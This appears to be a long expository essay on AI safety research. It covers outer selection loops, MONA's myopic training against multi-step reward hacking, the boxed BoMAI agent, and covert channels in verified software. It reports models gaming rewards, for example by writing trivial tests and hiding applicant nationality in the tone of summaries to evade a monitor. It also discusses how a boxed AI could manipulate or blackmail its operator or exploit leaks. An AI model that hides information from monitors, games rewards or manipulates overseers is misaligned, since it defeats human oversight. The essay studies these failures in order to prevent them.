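Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The channel was open and profitable, and they left it unused only because their learning rule gave an action no credit for what happened in later rounds.

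### What an outer selection loop restores

Developers often use a second learning process to tune the first one's settings, such as its learning rate. One such method, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel. Every T rounds, it compares their latest scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. The copies include everything the learners have learned, so the second process also selects among behaviours.

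When Krueger and colleagues added this loop, learners in large populations often failed both tests, even though the tasks, the rewards and the inner learning rule had not changed. Intervals of two or more rounds have this effect because an agent that cooperates throughout the interval finishes with a reward of 0, while one that defects throughout finishes with −1/2. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator. The inner rule pushes every agent towards defection, but the outer loop keeps replacing the agents that learn to defect.

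More surprisingly, some populations cooperated even when T was 1 and the outer loop compared only a single round. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating agents that don't learn, one of which switches to defection. It earns 1/2, and the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because it also defected the round before. From then on both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop eliminates defection within three more rounds. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 in its first round and disappears immediately, so in this simplified setting one-round selection can preserve cooperation but has trouble starting it.

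Non-myopic behaviour can arise even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and Krueger and colleagues used a version that ignores future rewards (γ = 0). In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still cooperated most of the time. It usually repeats its last action, so most of its defections follow other defections and earn −1/2, while most of its cooperations follow other cooperations and earn 0. Its estimates therefore mix the effect of the current action with the effect of the previous one. This happened only when the experimenters started the agent with an invented memory of a badly rewarded defection, and without that memory it always defected. The result still shows that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

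### Moving the learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, in which several learners each run in their own copy of the environment and move to a different copy after every round. A cooperating agent still improves the next round in the copy it leaves, but another agent benefits. The agent therefore can no longer gain from its own cooperation, even though the channel stays open and the learning rule is unchanged.

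Swapping reduced cooperation in both tests to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, and every Q-learning run then passed. The worst exception was a population of ten agents with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where showing readers an article increased their interest in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test of a weaker model could have missed it. Swapping made little difference to these changes, and Krueger and colleagues think this was because the copies of the service became so different that the best recommendations in one were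 no longer the best in another.

The recommender changed its readers even without the outer loop, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. A learning rule that hides an incentive removes reliance on the channel, so training no longer favours the outside effect, but the effect can still occur. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, since people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

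### Cutting the credit between two steps

The unit tests used learners with only one or two adjustable numbers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *MONA*. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They focused on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later reward, because an overseer may not recognize the early action as part of a plan.

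Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to increase

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

which is the reward at that step plus discounted rewards from every later step. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains it to increase

rᵢ + Aᵢ

instead. Here Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

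Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests when the model submits them, and the reward for the program is the fraction of the tests it passes. The credit for writing the tests is as follows, with invented numbers and no discounting.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reward for the program written next | 0.6 | 1.0 |
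| Credit to the test-writing step, ordinary training | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Credit to the test-writing step, MONA | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Credit to the test-writing step, MONA with the program's reward added to the approval | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the program's reward easy to earn. Under MONA, that reward no longer affects how the model learns to write tests, so training favours thorough ones, even though trivial tests would still raise the program's reward. The model continues to learn from that reward how to write code that passes. In the last row, the overseer waits to see how the program does before judging the tests, so the tests again get credit for the program's reward.

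MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In this example, if the overseer scored trivial tests at 0.95, perhaps because they are less likely to contain mistakes, MONA would favour them too.

Farquhar and colleagues express the difference with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward in its objective. Under MONA, arrows still run from an action to later states, but the rewards in those states are not part of the objective for that action, so the agent has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by persuading them that a bad action is good.

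### Results against ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues used two methods to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks with two steps each. The methods had the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In one task, the models wrote tests and then programs. The overseer, another language model, checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, a model asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests not used in training. The researchers told both models to act as bad programmers because Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.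 They believe the instruction affected what the models tried.

The other task was to assess loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first summarized an application, and then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

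0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinarily trained model scored above this limit, although the monitor almost never flagged its summaries. It had encoded nationality in their tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality in each application, this model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA-trained model's score stayed about the same, close to the limit.

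A third environment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole on a small grid, where a camera detects the box and ends the episode. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward counted towards each action. With one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't block the camera. The hack became more common as the number of steps grew. They derived the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, so this overseer was far better informed than most real ones would be.

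In Camera Dropbox, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA's short-sighted training taught it to stop. This is good evidence that the learning rule itself discouraged the hack and didn't merely keep the agent from discovering it, at least with such a well-informed overseer.

In another experiment, two agents competed in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to make them collude by taking turns winning at low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of colluding but settled into competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training never produced lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

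### The cost in capability

An agent trained with MONA can do more than copy its overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each new state, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, because it can choose the best action at each step. If the approval were based on a perfect policy, the agent would be optimal.

Real approval is less accurate, and Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. Their example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Leading players thought it looked like a blunder and recognized its brilliance only after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so MONA would have had trouble teaching it. A rule that excludes plans people can't understand excludes excellent plans as well as harmful ones. Farquhar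 and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this drawback with overseers that had to learn what to approve. Heath first confirmed the original contrast from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating their full training runs. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with predictions from simple trained classifiers. The best agent trained this way also never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

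This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to hack. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. His overseer also learned from examples of the hack and subtracted a predicted probability of hacking from its approval, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognize a hack.

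### Approval that depends on results

How the overseer forms its approval matters as much as the short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues tested an apparently sensible method in the loan task. They gave each summary to a second model that did not learn, let that model make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent being trained then had nothing to gain by coordinating with its own later step, but its summaries still earned credit for their consequences through the second model's decisions. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the second model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

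They expect the same problem if an overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning how the agent would get it. A better forecast would then make the approval less safe. To keep the credit from returning, the overseer has to judge whether a plan makes sense without learning how well it works.

Even with suitable approval, an agent trained with MONA can still complete a multi-step hack. The first step might earn a high reward for an unrelated reason, after which the agent needs little foresight to finish. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. They also show that a longer horizon doesn't always increase total reward, by constructing a decision problem in which looking two steps ahead leads to a worse result than looking one step ahead.

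### Which loop is the optimizer?

In the prisoner's dilemma test, the inner rule favoured defection and the outer loop favoured cooperation. Both are optimizers under the definition used from the start, but only the inner rule leaves the channel unused. Most machine learning involves several such loops. A training run adjusts a model's parameters, developers compare runs and keep one, and a company may later replace the model depending on how it performs with customers.

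To handle this, we can check the causal diagram for a path from the channel to any score that affects which model survives, not just to the rewards in the innermost objective. If there is such a path, some loop can give credit for using the channel. A safety claim about a deployed system should therefore cover all the loops that select it, however short the innermost one's time horizon is.

Retraining on new data doesn't necessarily restore the credit. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study predictors that change their own future data while the world also changes for other reasons. Their field distinguishes two goals. A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. An optimal model has the lowest error after deployment, counting its influence on the data. The two can differ, as Krueger and colleagues' first test shows. If the predictor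 always guesses zero for the first number and g for the second, and the first has variance 1 when g is at most 0.5, its long-run error is

L(g) = 2 + g², if g is at most 0.5

L(g) = 1 + g², if g is above 0.5.

Repeated retraining settles at g = 0, where the error is 2, because zero is always the best guess for the data already collected. A guess just above 0.5 reduces the error to about 1.25, but a developer who only refits the model to past data will never move towards it. A developer who releases several versions and keeps the one with the lowest live error may well move towards it. Because the world also changes on its own, that developer may be unable to tell whether the chosen version did best by predicting better, by influencing its users or by luck.

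A loop of this kind can restore the credit without much selection. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a model that benefits from the channel. If a developer trains five models and compares them in use, the chance that at least one benefits is about 5%. With 100 models, it is about 63%. Such a model has an advantage in the comparison even though training never rewarded it for using the channel. This agrees with Krueger and colleagues' finding that larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures.

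Some researchers have begun to write rules for the outer loops as well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warned that an AI system trained for long-term accuracy might gain by making the world more predictable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops that paper's proposal for a predictor with no goals of its own. It requires "consequence-invariant training", in which the effects of the deployed predictions must not influence how the predictor learns. Under this requirement, developers also may not use errors after deployment to choose between saved versions of the model. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such training as removing the predictor's incentive to manipulate people or gain influence.

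This closes the gap that population-based training exposed, but developers would have to avoid selecting models based on errors in use, which are often the clearest sign that a model has stopped working. Part of the boundary would then depend on the developers' conduct, which nobody can check by reading the training code. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also considers whether training might produce dangerous, imperfect predictors before it reaches the honest one.

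The trained model may itself be another optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues warned, and its plans can extend beyond its training horizon. Language models learn to predict the next word or part of a word, yet they write coherent paragraphs because the people who wrote their training text planned ahead. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a sufficiently established character might pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded.

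In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary training, the model still kept nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. They suspect that training before the experiment had already made the model tend to avoid the subject, and that this tendency determined which strategies it tried.

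A short-sighted learning rule can remove an inherited habit if the habit lowers the immediate score. Blocking the camera, for example, lowered the score when the overseer disapproved. MONA does not train against a habit that doesn't lower the score at the step where it occurs.

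## A boxed agent with a proof of limited ambition

MONA shortens the horizon of training, but the trained model may still plan further ahead. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, avoid this problem by studying an agent defined entirely by equations, so the short horizon is part of the agent itself. They also specify the room it runs in. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the agent will probably end up with no reason to seek power outside the room, which is close to a guarantee by design.

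Cohen and colleagues call the agent BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It is based on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Nobody could run BoMAI on a real computer, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would eventually seek power for much the same reason Omohundro gave, since an agent that controlled the world could keep its reward at the maximum. They present BoMAI as an exception to this argument.

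### The agent and its room

BoMAI works in episodes of m steps. At each step it prints text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator and the computer are in a sealed room with one door. If the operator presses the button to open it, every remaining step of the episode gets a reward of zero, and the door opens only after the episode has ended. The next episode begins when an operator enters and starts it. A time limit ensures that every episode ends. The computer has no network connection and runs an operating system with a formal proof of correctness, though faulty hardware can undermine such proofs.

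BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ,

the rewards of the current episode, and gives no weight to later ones. To predict those rewards it uses a world-model, a program that takes actions as input and produces observations and rewards. BoMAI considers a huge set of world-models, starts with a prior probability for each, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. It then plans with the single most probable one.

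In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. BoMAI asks for the mentor with probability

p = min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant and the information gain measures how much the episode should teach it about the world and the mentor. The mentor is there because an agent that explored out of its own curiosity might try something disastrous just to find out what happens.

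### Why the outside world should not matter

Cohen and colleagues draw a causal graph of this arrangement. During an episode, arrows run from BoMAI's actions to the state of the room, which includes the operator, and from the room to the rewards. No arrow links the room to the outside world until the episode is over. The operator can then leave, act and return, so an action can affect rewards along two paths:

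action → room → rewards of this episode

action → room → door opens → outside world → room → rewards of later episodes

BoMAI counts only the rewards at the end of the first path, which doesn't pass through the outside world. Suppose BoMAI could talk the operator into a scheme that would lower its reward by 0.1 in this episode but raise it by 3 in each of the next 1,000. An agent that counted all its rewards would gain 2,999.9, but BoMAI would lose 0.1. The calculation that gave Omohundro's chess robot a reason to resist the off switch therefore gives BoMAI no reason to arrange anything in the outside world.

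It also gives BoMAI no reason to avoid affecting the outside world. If two plans earn the same reward in the episode but one would cause havoc afterwards, BoMAI ranks them equally, and the definition breaks the tie arbitrarily.

### The theorems and what they need

Cohen and colleagues prove results about BoMAI's competence as well as its safety, because a useless agent would be easy to make safe.

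| Result | Conclusion | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration | The expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite | Prior support |
| Two prediction theorems | Predictions approach the true probabilities, both for the mentor's behaviour and for BoMAI's own | Prior support |
| Human-level intelligence | In the long run, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's would be | Prior support |
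| Eventual benignity | With a severe enough memory penalty, BoMAI probably reaches a point after which it never plans with a world-model that makes outside events useful | Prior support, the memory assumption and an untampered computer |

Prior support means that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities BoMAI considers. Its priors must also have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. The first theorem follows from this. In each episode, BoMAI learns on average at least p times the information gain from exploring, and p is at most η times that gain. It therefore learns at least p²/η per episode on average, and since the total is finite, the sum of p² must be finite too. BoMAI may still need the mentor indefinitely. If p were 1/i in episode i, for example, the sum of p² would be finite, but BoMAI would call on the mentor about 14 times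 in the first million episodes and never stop completely.

The prediction theorems cover only what the mentor and BoMAI actually do. They don't imply that BoMAI correctly predicts the results of untried plans, and the safety problem arises from those plans.

### Two models that fit the same history

BoMAI acts on what it has learned, which may differ from the actual world that the causal graph describes. The rewards of a finished episode are stored as numbers in the computer's memory, so they can still change even though they seem out of reach.

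BoMAI will therefore consider at least two kinds of world-model, one in which its reward is the number the operator types and one in which it is the number the computer stores. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the history equally well, but the best plan differs between them. Under the stored-reward model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the box that later alters the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that putting an agent in a situation whose causal graph has good properties is not enough to make it behave well.

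Their remedy is a prior that penalizes memory. Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, that works in two phases. During an episode it can write predictions, but it has only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes its memory is unlimited, but it can't write any predictions. Its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ,

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. Smaller values penalize memory more heavily.

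The typed-reward model only needs to track the room during an episode, and can compute what happened outside afterwards, when memory use isn't penalized. The stored-reward model has to fit a simulation of the outside world into its ℓ cells, because its prediction depends on what the operator will do after leaving and must be written before the episode ends. Suppose the two models need 1,000 and 1,010 cells and have equal weight otherwise. With β at 1/2, the prior favours the typed-reward model by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Evidence cannot change this ratio while both models predict the same history, so BoMAI keeps planning with the typed-reward model.

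### From the memory penalty to the safety theorem

In the general result, a world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some real quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The number the operator types is such a quantity, provided the room is sealed. The memory assumption is that any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

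The proof relies on BoMAI's chosen world-model eventually becoming accurate. If β is small enough, the chosen model probably also stops needing more memory than the true model. Under the memory assumption, an accurate model that needs no more memory than the true one is benign. BoMAI therefore probably ends up planning only with benign models.

How strong "probably" is depends on β. If the true model has 1,000 times the combined prior weight of all models that use more memory, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to one of them is at most 1 in 1,000. But a designer can't calculate how small β has to be, because this ratio depends on the true model, which nobody knows. A smaller β also weakens the assurance about the mentor, because it lowers the true model's prior weight, and the proof's upper limit on the sum of p² is inversely proportional to that weight. If the true model needs 1,000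 cells, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/4 divides the weight by more than 10³⁰⁰.

The penalty itself had an omission. The 2020 paper measured memory only by the length of the tape, but a Turing machine can also store information in its internal states. A machine with enough states could simulate the outside world with hardly any tape, which would make the memory assumption false. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended version of the work, corrected this by defining memory as

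ℓ + log₂ S,

where S is the number of states, because doubling the states is equivalent to adding one cell. The earlier definition had left out a channel in much the same way as an experimenter's specification can.

Cohen and colleagues also looked for evidence that larger environments take more memory to model. They took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network among the above-average entries for each. The networks generally grew with the task, from 8 units in the widest layer for a pendulum described by three numbers to 400 for a two-legged walker described by 24. This is weak support, as they acknowledge. The networks chose actions rather than modeling environments, and their width is only a rough measure of memory. For a harder version of the walking task, also described by 24 numbers, the widest layer had 1,600 units. The assumption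 also covers every possible world-model, so a single compact exception would make it false even if the trend generally held.

### What the proof takes for granted about the room

The theorem is about what BoMAI comes to predict. The proof doesn't address whether the walls physically seal the room. The sealed room isn't among the formal assumptions, but the memory assumption implicitly depends on it.

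Suppose the room has a leak that lets BoMAI's text reach someone outside who can influence the operator before the episode ends. The reward then really does depend on outside events that BoMAI caused. A perfectly accurate world-model would include that dependence, so the true model would not be benign. The memory assumption would then require the true model to need more memory than itself, which is impossible. (The definition puts no limit on how artificial a "real quantity" may be, so this argument takes it to mean something natural, such as the typed reward.)

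A leak has this effect only if it runs both out of the box and back in within one episode. If street noise puts the operator in a bad mood, the reward depends on the outside world but not on anything BoMAI did there. If the computer's heat warms the building next door, BoMAI affects the outside world, but its reward doesn't depend on that effect.

Cohen and colleagues propose a design for the room that they think a country or a large company could afford. The operator works in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds it, followed by a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. Airtight doors lead through the layers, and pressure sensors monitor both vacuums. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart.

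BoMAI's designers describe the room as opaque to every known way for information to travel. Gravity still passes through all its layers, as Yudkowsky's example of the pebble and the Moon implies, though it is hard to see how anyone could use it to change a reward. Ordinary connections, such as the computer's power supply, are a more realistic concern. The power supply was probably one of the channels that affected Layzell's circuits. The designers of such a room would have to find every channel like this, which several experimenters in the earlier cases failed to do. They would have one advantage, because a channel matters to BoMAI's incentives only if it completes the round trip before the episode ends.

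### Manipulating the operator

The setup allows BoMAI to earn reward through anything inside the room, including the operator's mind. It therefore has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Participants in an online discussion of an early draft argued that once BoMAI predicts people well, it will manipulate the operator whenever an honest answer would earn less than the maximum reward, so it will never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator.

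Cohen and colleagues reply that deception of this kind isn't catastrophic, so people can keep adjusting the arrangement until it works. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators, now better informed, ask BoMAI for the best argument that its next proposal will fail. In the discussion, one of them also suggested placing a second person behind a partition to watch the operator for signs of manipulation and end the episode if any appeared.

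The reply assumes that a manipulated operator does no great harm after leaving. A critic in the discussion worried that an operator might come out converted to a persuasive and damaging set of ideas and spread them. BoMAI would gain nothing from that, but it could happen as a by-product of winning the operator over. The author answered that such surprising results are unlikely unless something is optimizing for them. The evolved circuits fit this answer to some extent, since they caused no reported disturbance, but BoMAI's output is text that it has optimized to influence a person.

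Repeated adjustment also increases the risk. If 1% of the ways to manipulate an operator would be catastrophic, a team that gives up after the first failure faces a 1% risk, while a team that blocks each method and tries again faces a risk of about 40% after 50 failures, assuming each is an independent draw.

Blackmail is a more direct danger. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it maximum reward, and because its objective doesn't include the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. They add that a threat of worldwide catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available to it. The first answer is sound if the operator remembers it, but BoMAI needs to frighten the operator only until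 the episode ends.

### The period before the limit

The safety theorem guarantees that BoMAI will eventually plan only with benign models, but not by any particular time. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer only informal arguments about the period before that. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. They think BoMAI would need much longer to learn enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. They admit that this is "hand-waving" and point out that no other algorithm for general intelligence had even an eventual guarantee.

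The order of learning they describe is plausible, but learning about the door may not settle the matter, because a stored-reward model is consistent with everything BoMAI has seen by the time the door opens. Only the memory penalty separates that model from the typed-reward model, and the theorem doesn't show how soon the penalty takes effect.

The early draft shows how long that could be. It penalized computing time instead of memory, and a participant in the discussion noticed that a world-model could avoid the penalty by carrying a precomputed table of predictions for the first N episodes, so that it did almost no computing during them. The participant estimated that the penalty would start to matter only when N exceeded the number of episodes that were physically possible. The author conceded that he had not realized how bad the problem was at finite times. The asymptotic result still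 held, but the penalty behind it would have had no effect in any real lifetime. The published versions penalize memory, but they don't specify when the result would begin to hold either.

### What such an agent could be used for

An operator can reward only what they can judge before leaving the room, and because leaving ends the episode, BoMAI also has a reason to keep them there. Suppose an operator describes some symptoms at step 3 of 10 and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, saying so would send the operator to hospital and BoMAI would lose up to 7 points, so it will answer no. The author accepted the example and agreed that the promise covers only tasks that an operator can turn into a reward without leaving. Giving a single reward that ends the episode would remove this incentive to answer falsely.

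Much research could still be done within these limits. A cancer specialist could ask for a research proposal, test it outside and return knowing more, even if the proposal failed. Critics replied that every answer is optimized to sound good, including any argument against the previous answer. Checking the answers in separate episodes would require following a tree of arguments and counterarguments that grows exponentially.

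Cohen and colleagues describe two variants that try to reward correctness. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question before the operator decides, and both lose if the door opens early. The other has no operator-assigned reward. The operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability c that it will happen, and BoMAI tries to maximize the expected value of

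log c if the event happens, or log (1 − c) if it does not.

If an operator raises their probability for an event from 0.5 to 0.9 and the event happens, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.11. The score rewards BoMAI for leaving the operator with accurate beliefs, though not necessarily for using honest arguments. BoMAI forecasts the event itself from a record of how past events turned out, and its model treats that record as something BoMAI can't influence, so it has no reason to rig the outcome. Cohen and colleagues note that this variant also needs the box, because outside it the agent could gain by seizing power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

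### Agent, box or match

The causal graph makes it possible to change the agent and the room separately and see which change removes the boundary.

| Rewards the agent counts | Room | Can events outside raise those rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| This episode only | Sealed until the episode ends | No |
| This episode only | Leaks in both directions during the episode | Yes, through the leak |
| Later episodes too | Sealed until the episode ends | Yes, when the operator leaves and returns |

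The proof needs both a short horizon and a sealed room, so it places the boundary in the match between the agent's horizon and the moment when the door opens. A short horizon does not contain BoMAI in a leaky room, and a sealed room would not remove AIXI's reasons to seek power outside. One author agreed in the discussion that BoMAI lacks outside goals only if the box is secure. BoMAI's world-model must also represent the match, which the memory penalty is meant to ensure.

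If the match fails, BoMAI's ability to learn works against its designers. If its own behaviour or the mentor's ever reveals a two-way leak, the prediction theorems imply that BoMAI will learn to predict the leak's effects accurately, and it will then use the leak whenever that increases its expected reward. Layzell's algorithm could find the radio waves in his laboratory only by chance, whereas BoMAI would plan how to use them.

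Even a perfect match establishes only that BoMAI's plans eventually have no goals outside the room. The operator still carries its answers out, and those answers change the world, which is the only reason people would build such a machine.

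## Verified software on imperfect hardware

Nobody can build BoMAI to find out which assumption of its proof would fail first. Computer security offers a similar case with working machines. Engineers have proved that the core of an operating system keeps programs apart. Their proofs cover every program that could run on the system, including an optimizer that searches for a way out. Researchers have since shown that real memory chips and processors behave in ways the proofs' mathematical model leaves out.

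### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. For example, a company might rent a tax program but not want the vendor to see its accounts. The operating system can stop the program from sending the vendor messages or leaving files for it. But the vendor also receives a copy of the bill, so the program could encode a few digits of the accounts in the price. Some systems also refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. On such a system, the tax program can signal one bit by opening or closing a file that it only has permission to read, and the vendor can receive the bit by trying to open the same file for writing.

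The program can also alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, while another program watches for changes in speed. Lampson calls this kind of path a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information at all. The signal is noisy, but noise only slows it down. If the receiver misreads each bit with probability p, information theory gives the channel a capacity of

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

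bits per signal. With p at 0.49, which is barely better than guessing, the capacity is about 0.0003 bits. A program that sends 1,000 signals a second could still leak a 128-bit encryption key in a little over seven minutes.

Complete isolation would prevent this, but an isolated program could do very little, because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information. Lampson proposes trusting the operating system to control what enters each covert channel, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Both approaches require a list of the channels, and he doubts that a rigorous method exists for finding them all in even a moderately complex system. According to a lecture summary from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed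 to require an unreasonable sacrifice of performance.

Lampson also describes the boundary as a constraint that someone can impose on a program when it runs. He writes that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program".

### Noninterference between two users

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced noninterference, a precise standard for keeping users apart. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees.

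Suppose Ada and Ben share a computer, and Ben must learn nothing about Ada's work. Let w be any sequence of commands from the two of them, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with Ada's commands deleted. Ada does not interfere with Ben if

out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every w,

where out is everything the computer shows Ben.

The computer has 100 blocks of storage. Ada saves a file of 60 blocks, and when Ben tries to save one of 50, his save fails because the disk is full. If we delete Ada's command, Ben's save succeeds. The system therefore fails the test even though Ben can't open Ada's file, because he has learned that she stored something large. Giving each of them a fixed 50 blocks solves the problem, since Ada's commands then can't affect Ben's results.

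Noninterference has the same form as freedom from reliance, with Ben's view in place of the score and Ada's actions in place of the omitted variables. But it has to hold for every sequence of commands, which no amount of testing could establish, though a proof can because it applies to a mathematical description of the system.

The result also depends on what the description includes. If Ada's work keeps the disk busy, Ben's request might take 9 milliseconds instead of 4. The computer still passes the test, because `out` lists the answers Ben receives but not when they arrive. Adding arrival times to the list would require modeling everything that affects the computer's speed.

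### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and decides which programs may use which memory. In 2009, as the seL4 project explains, its developers proved that the kernel's C code does what a formal specification describes. They later showed that the compiled program matches the code, so users need not trust the compiler, and that the specification implies strong security properties. One of these is confidentiality, a form of noninterference. The proofs also rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, though seL4 warns that not every property is available on every platform.

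The developers publish what they had to assume in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of hand-written, low-level code are correct |
| Start-up | About 1,200 lines of code leave the kernel in the right initial state |
| Hardware | It behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions |
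| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and doing so does not change its behaviour |
| Other devices | None of them overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly |
| Information channels (confidentiality only) | The model of the hardware includes every relevant one |

The developers know that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof covers channels that use storage inside the kernel but doesn't cover timing. The developers write that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute". More proof could remove some of the other assumptions, and they have already verified an earlier version of the start-up code. But they accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check those by other means.

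### Rowhammer and Spectre

Software isolation relies on a model of memory in which a location keeps its value until some program writes to it. Main memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in cells packed closely in rows. In 2014 researchers showed that on many memory chips, accessing one row very frequently could disturb the charges in neighbouring rows enough to change some of their bits. Because of this effect, known as Rowhammer, a program can alter memory that it has no permission to write. A kernel may check every request correctly and still fail to prevent the change, because the program never makes a forbidden request. Thompson's circuit similarly depended on the difference between digital devices and the analogue parts they are made of.

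seL4's developers do warn that their predictions fail if a cosmic ray changes the memory. But cosmic rays strike at random, so engineers can measure how often they change a bit and plan for that rate. A program can make Rowhammer errors more common by choosing which memory it accesses. An error rate measured with ordinary programs is therefore a poor guide to what a program might cause if someone had optimized it to produce errors.

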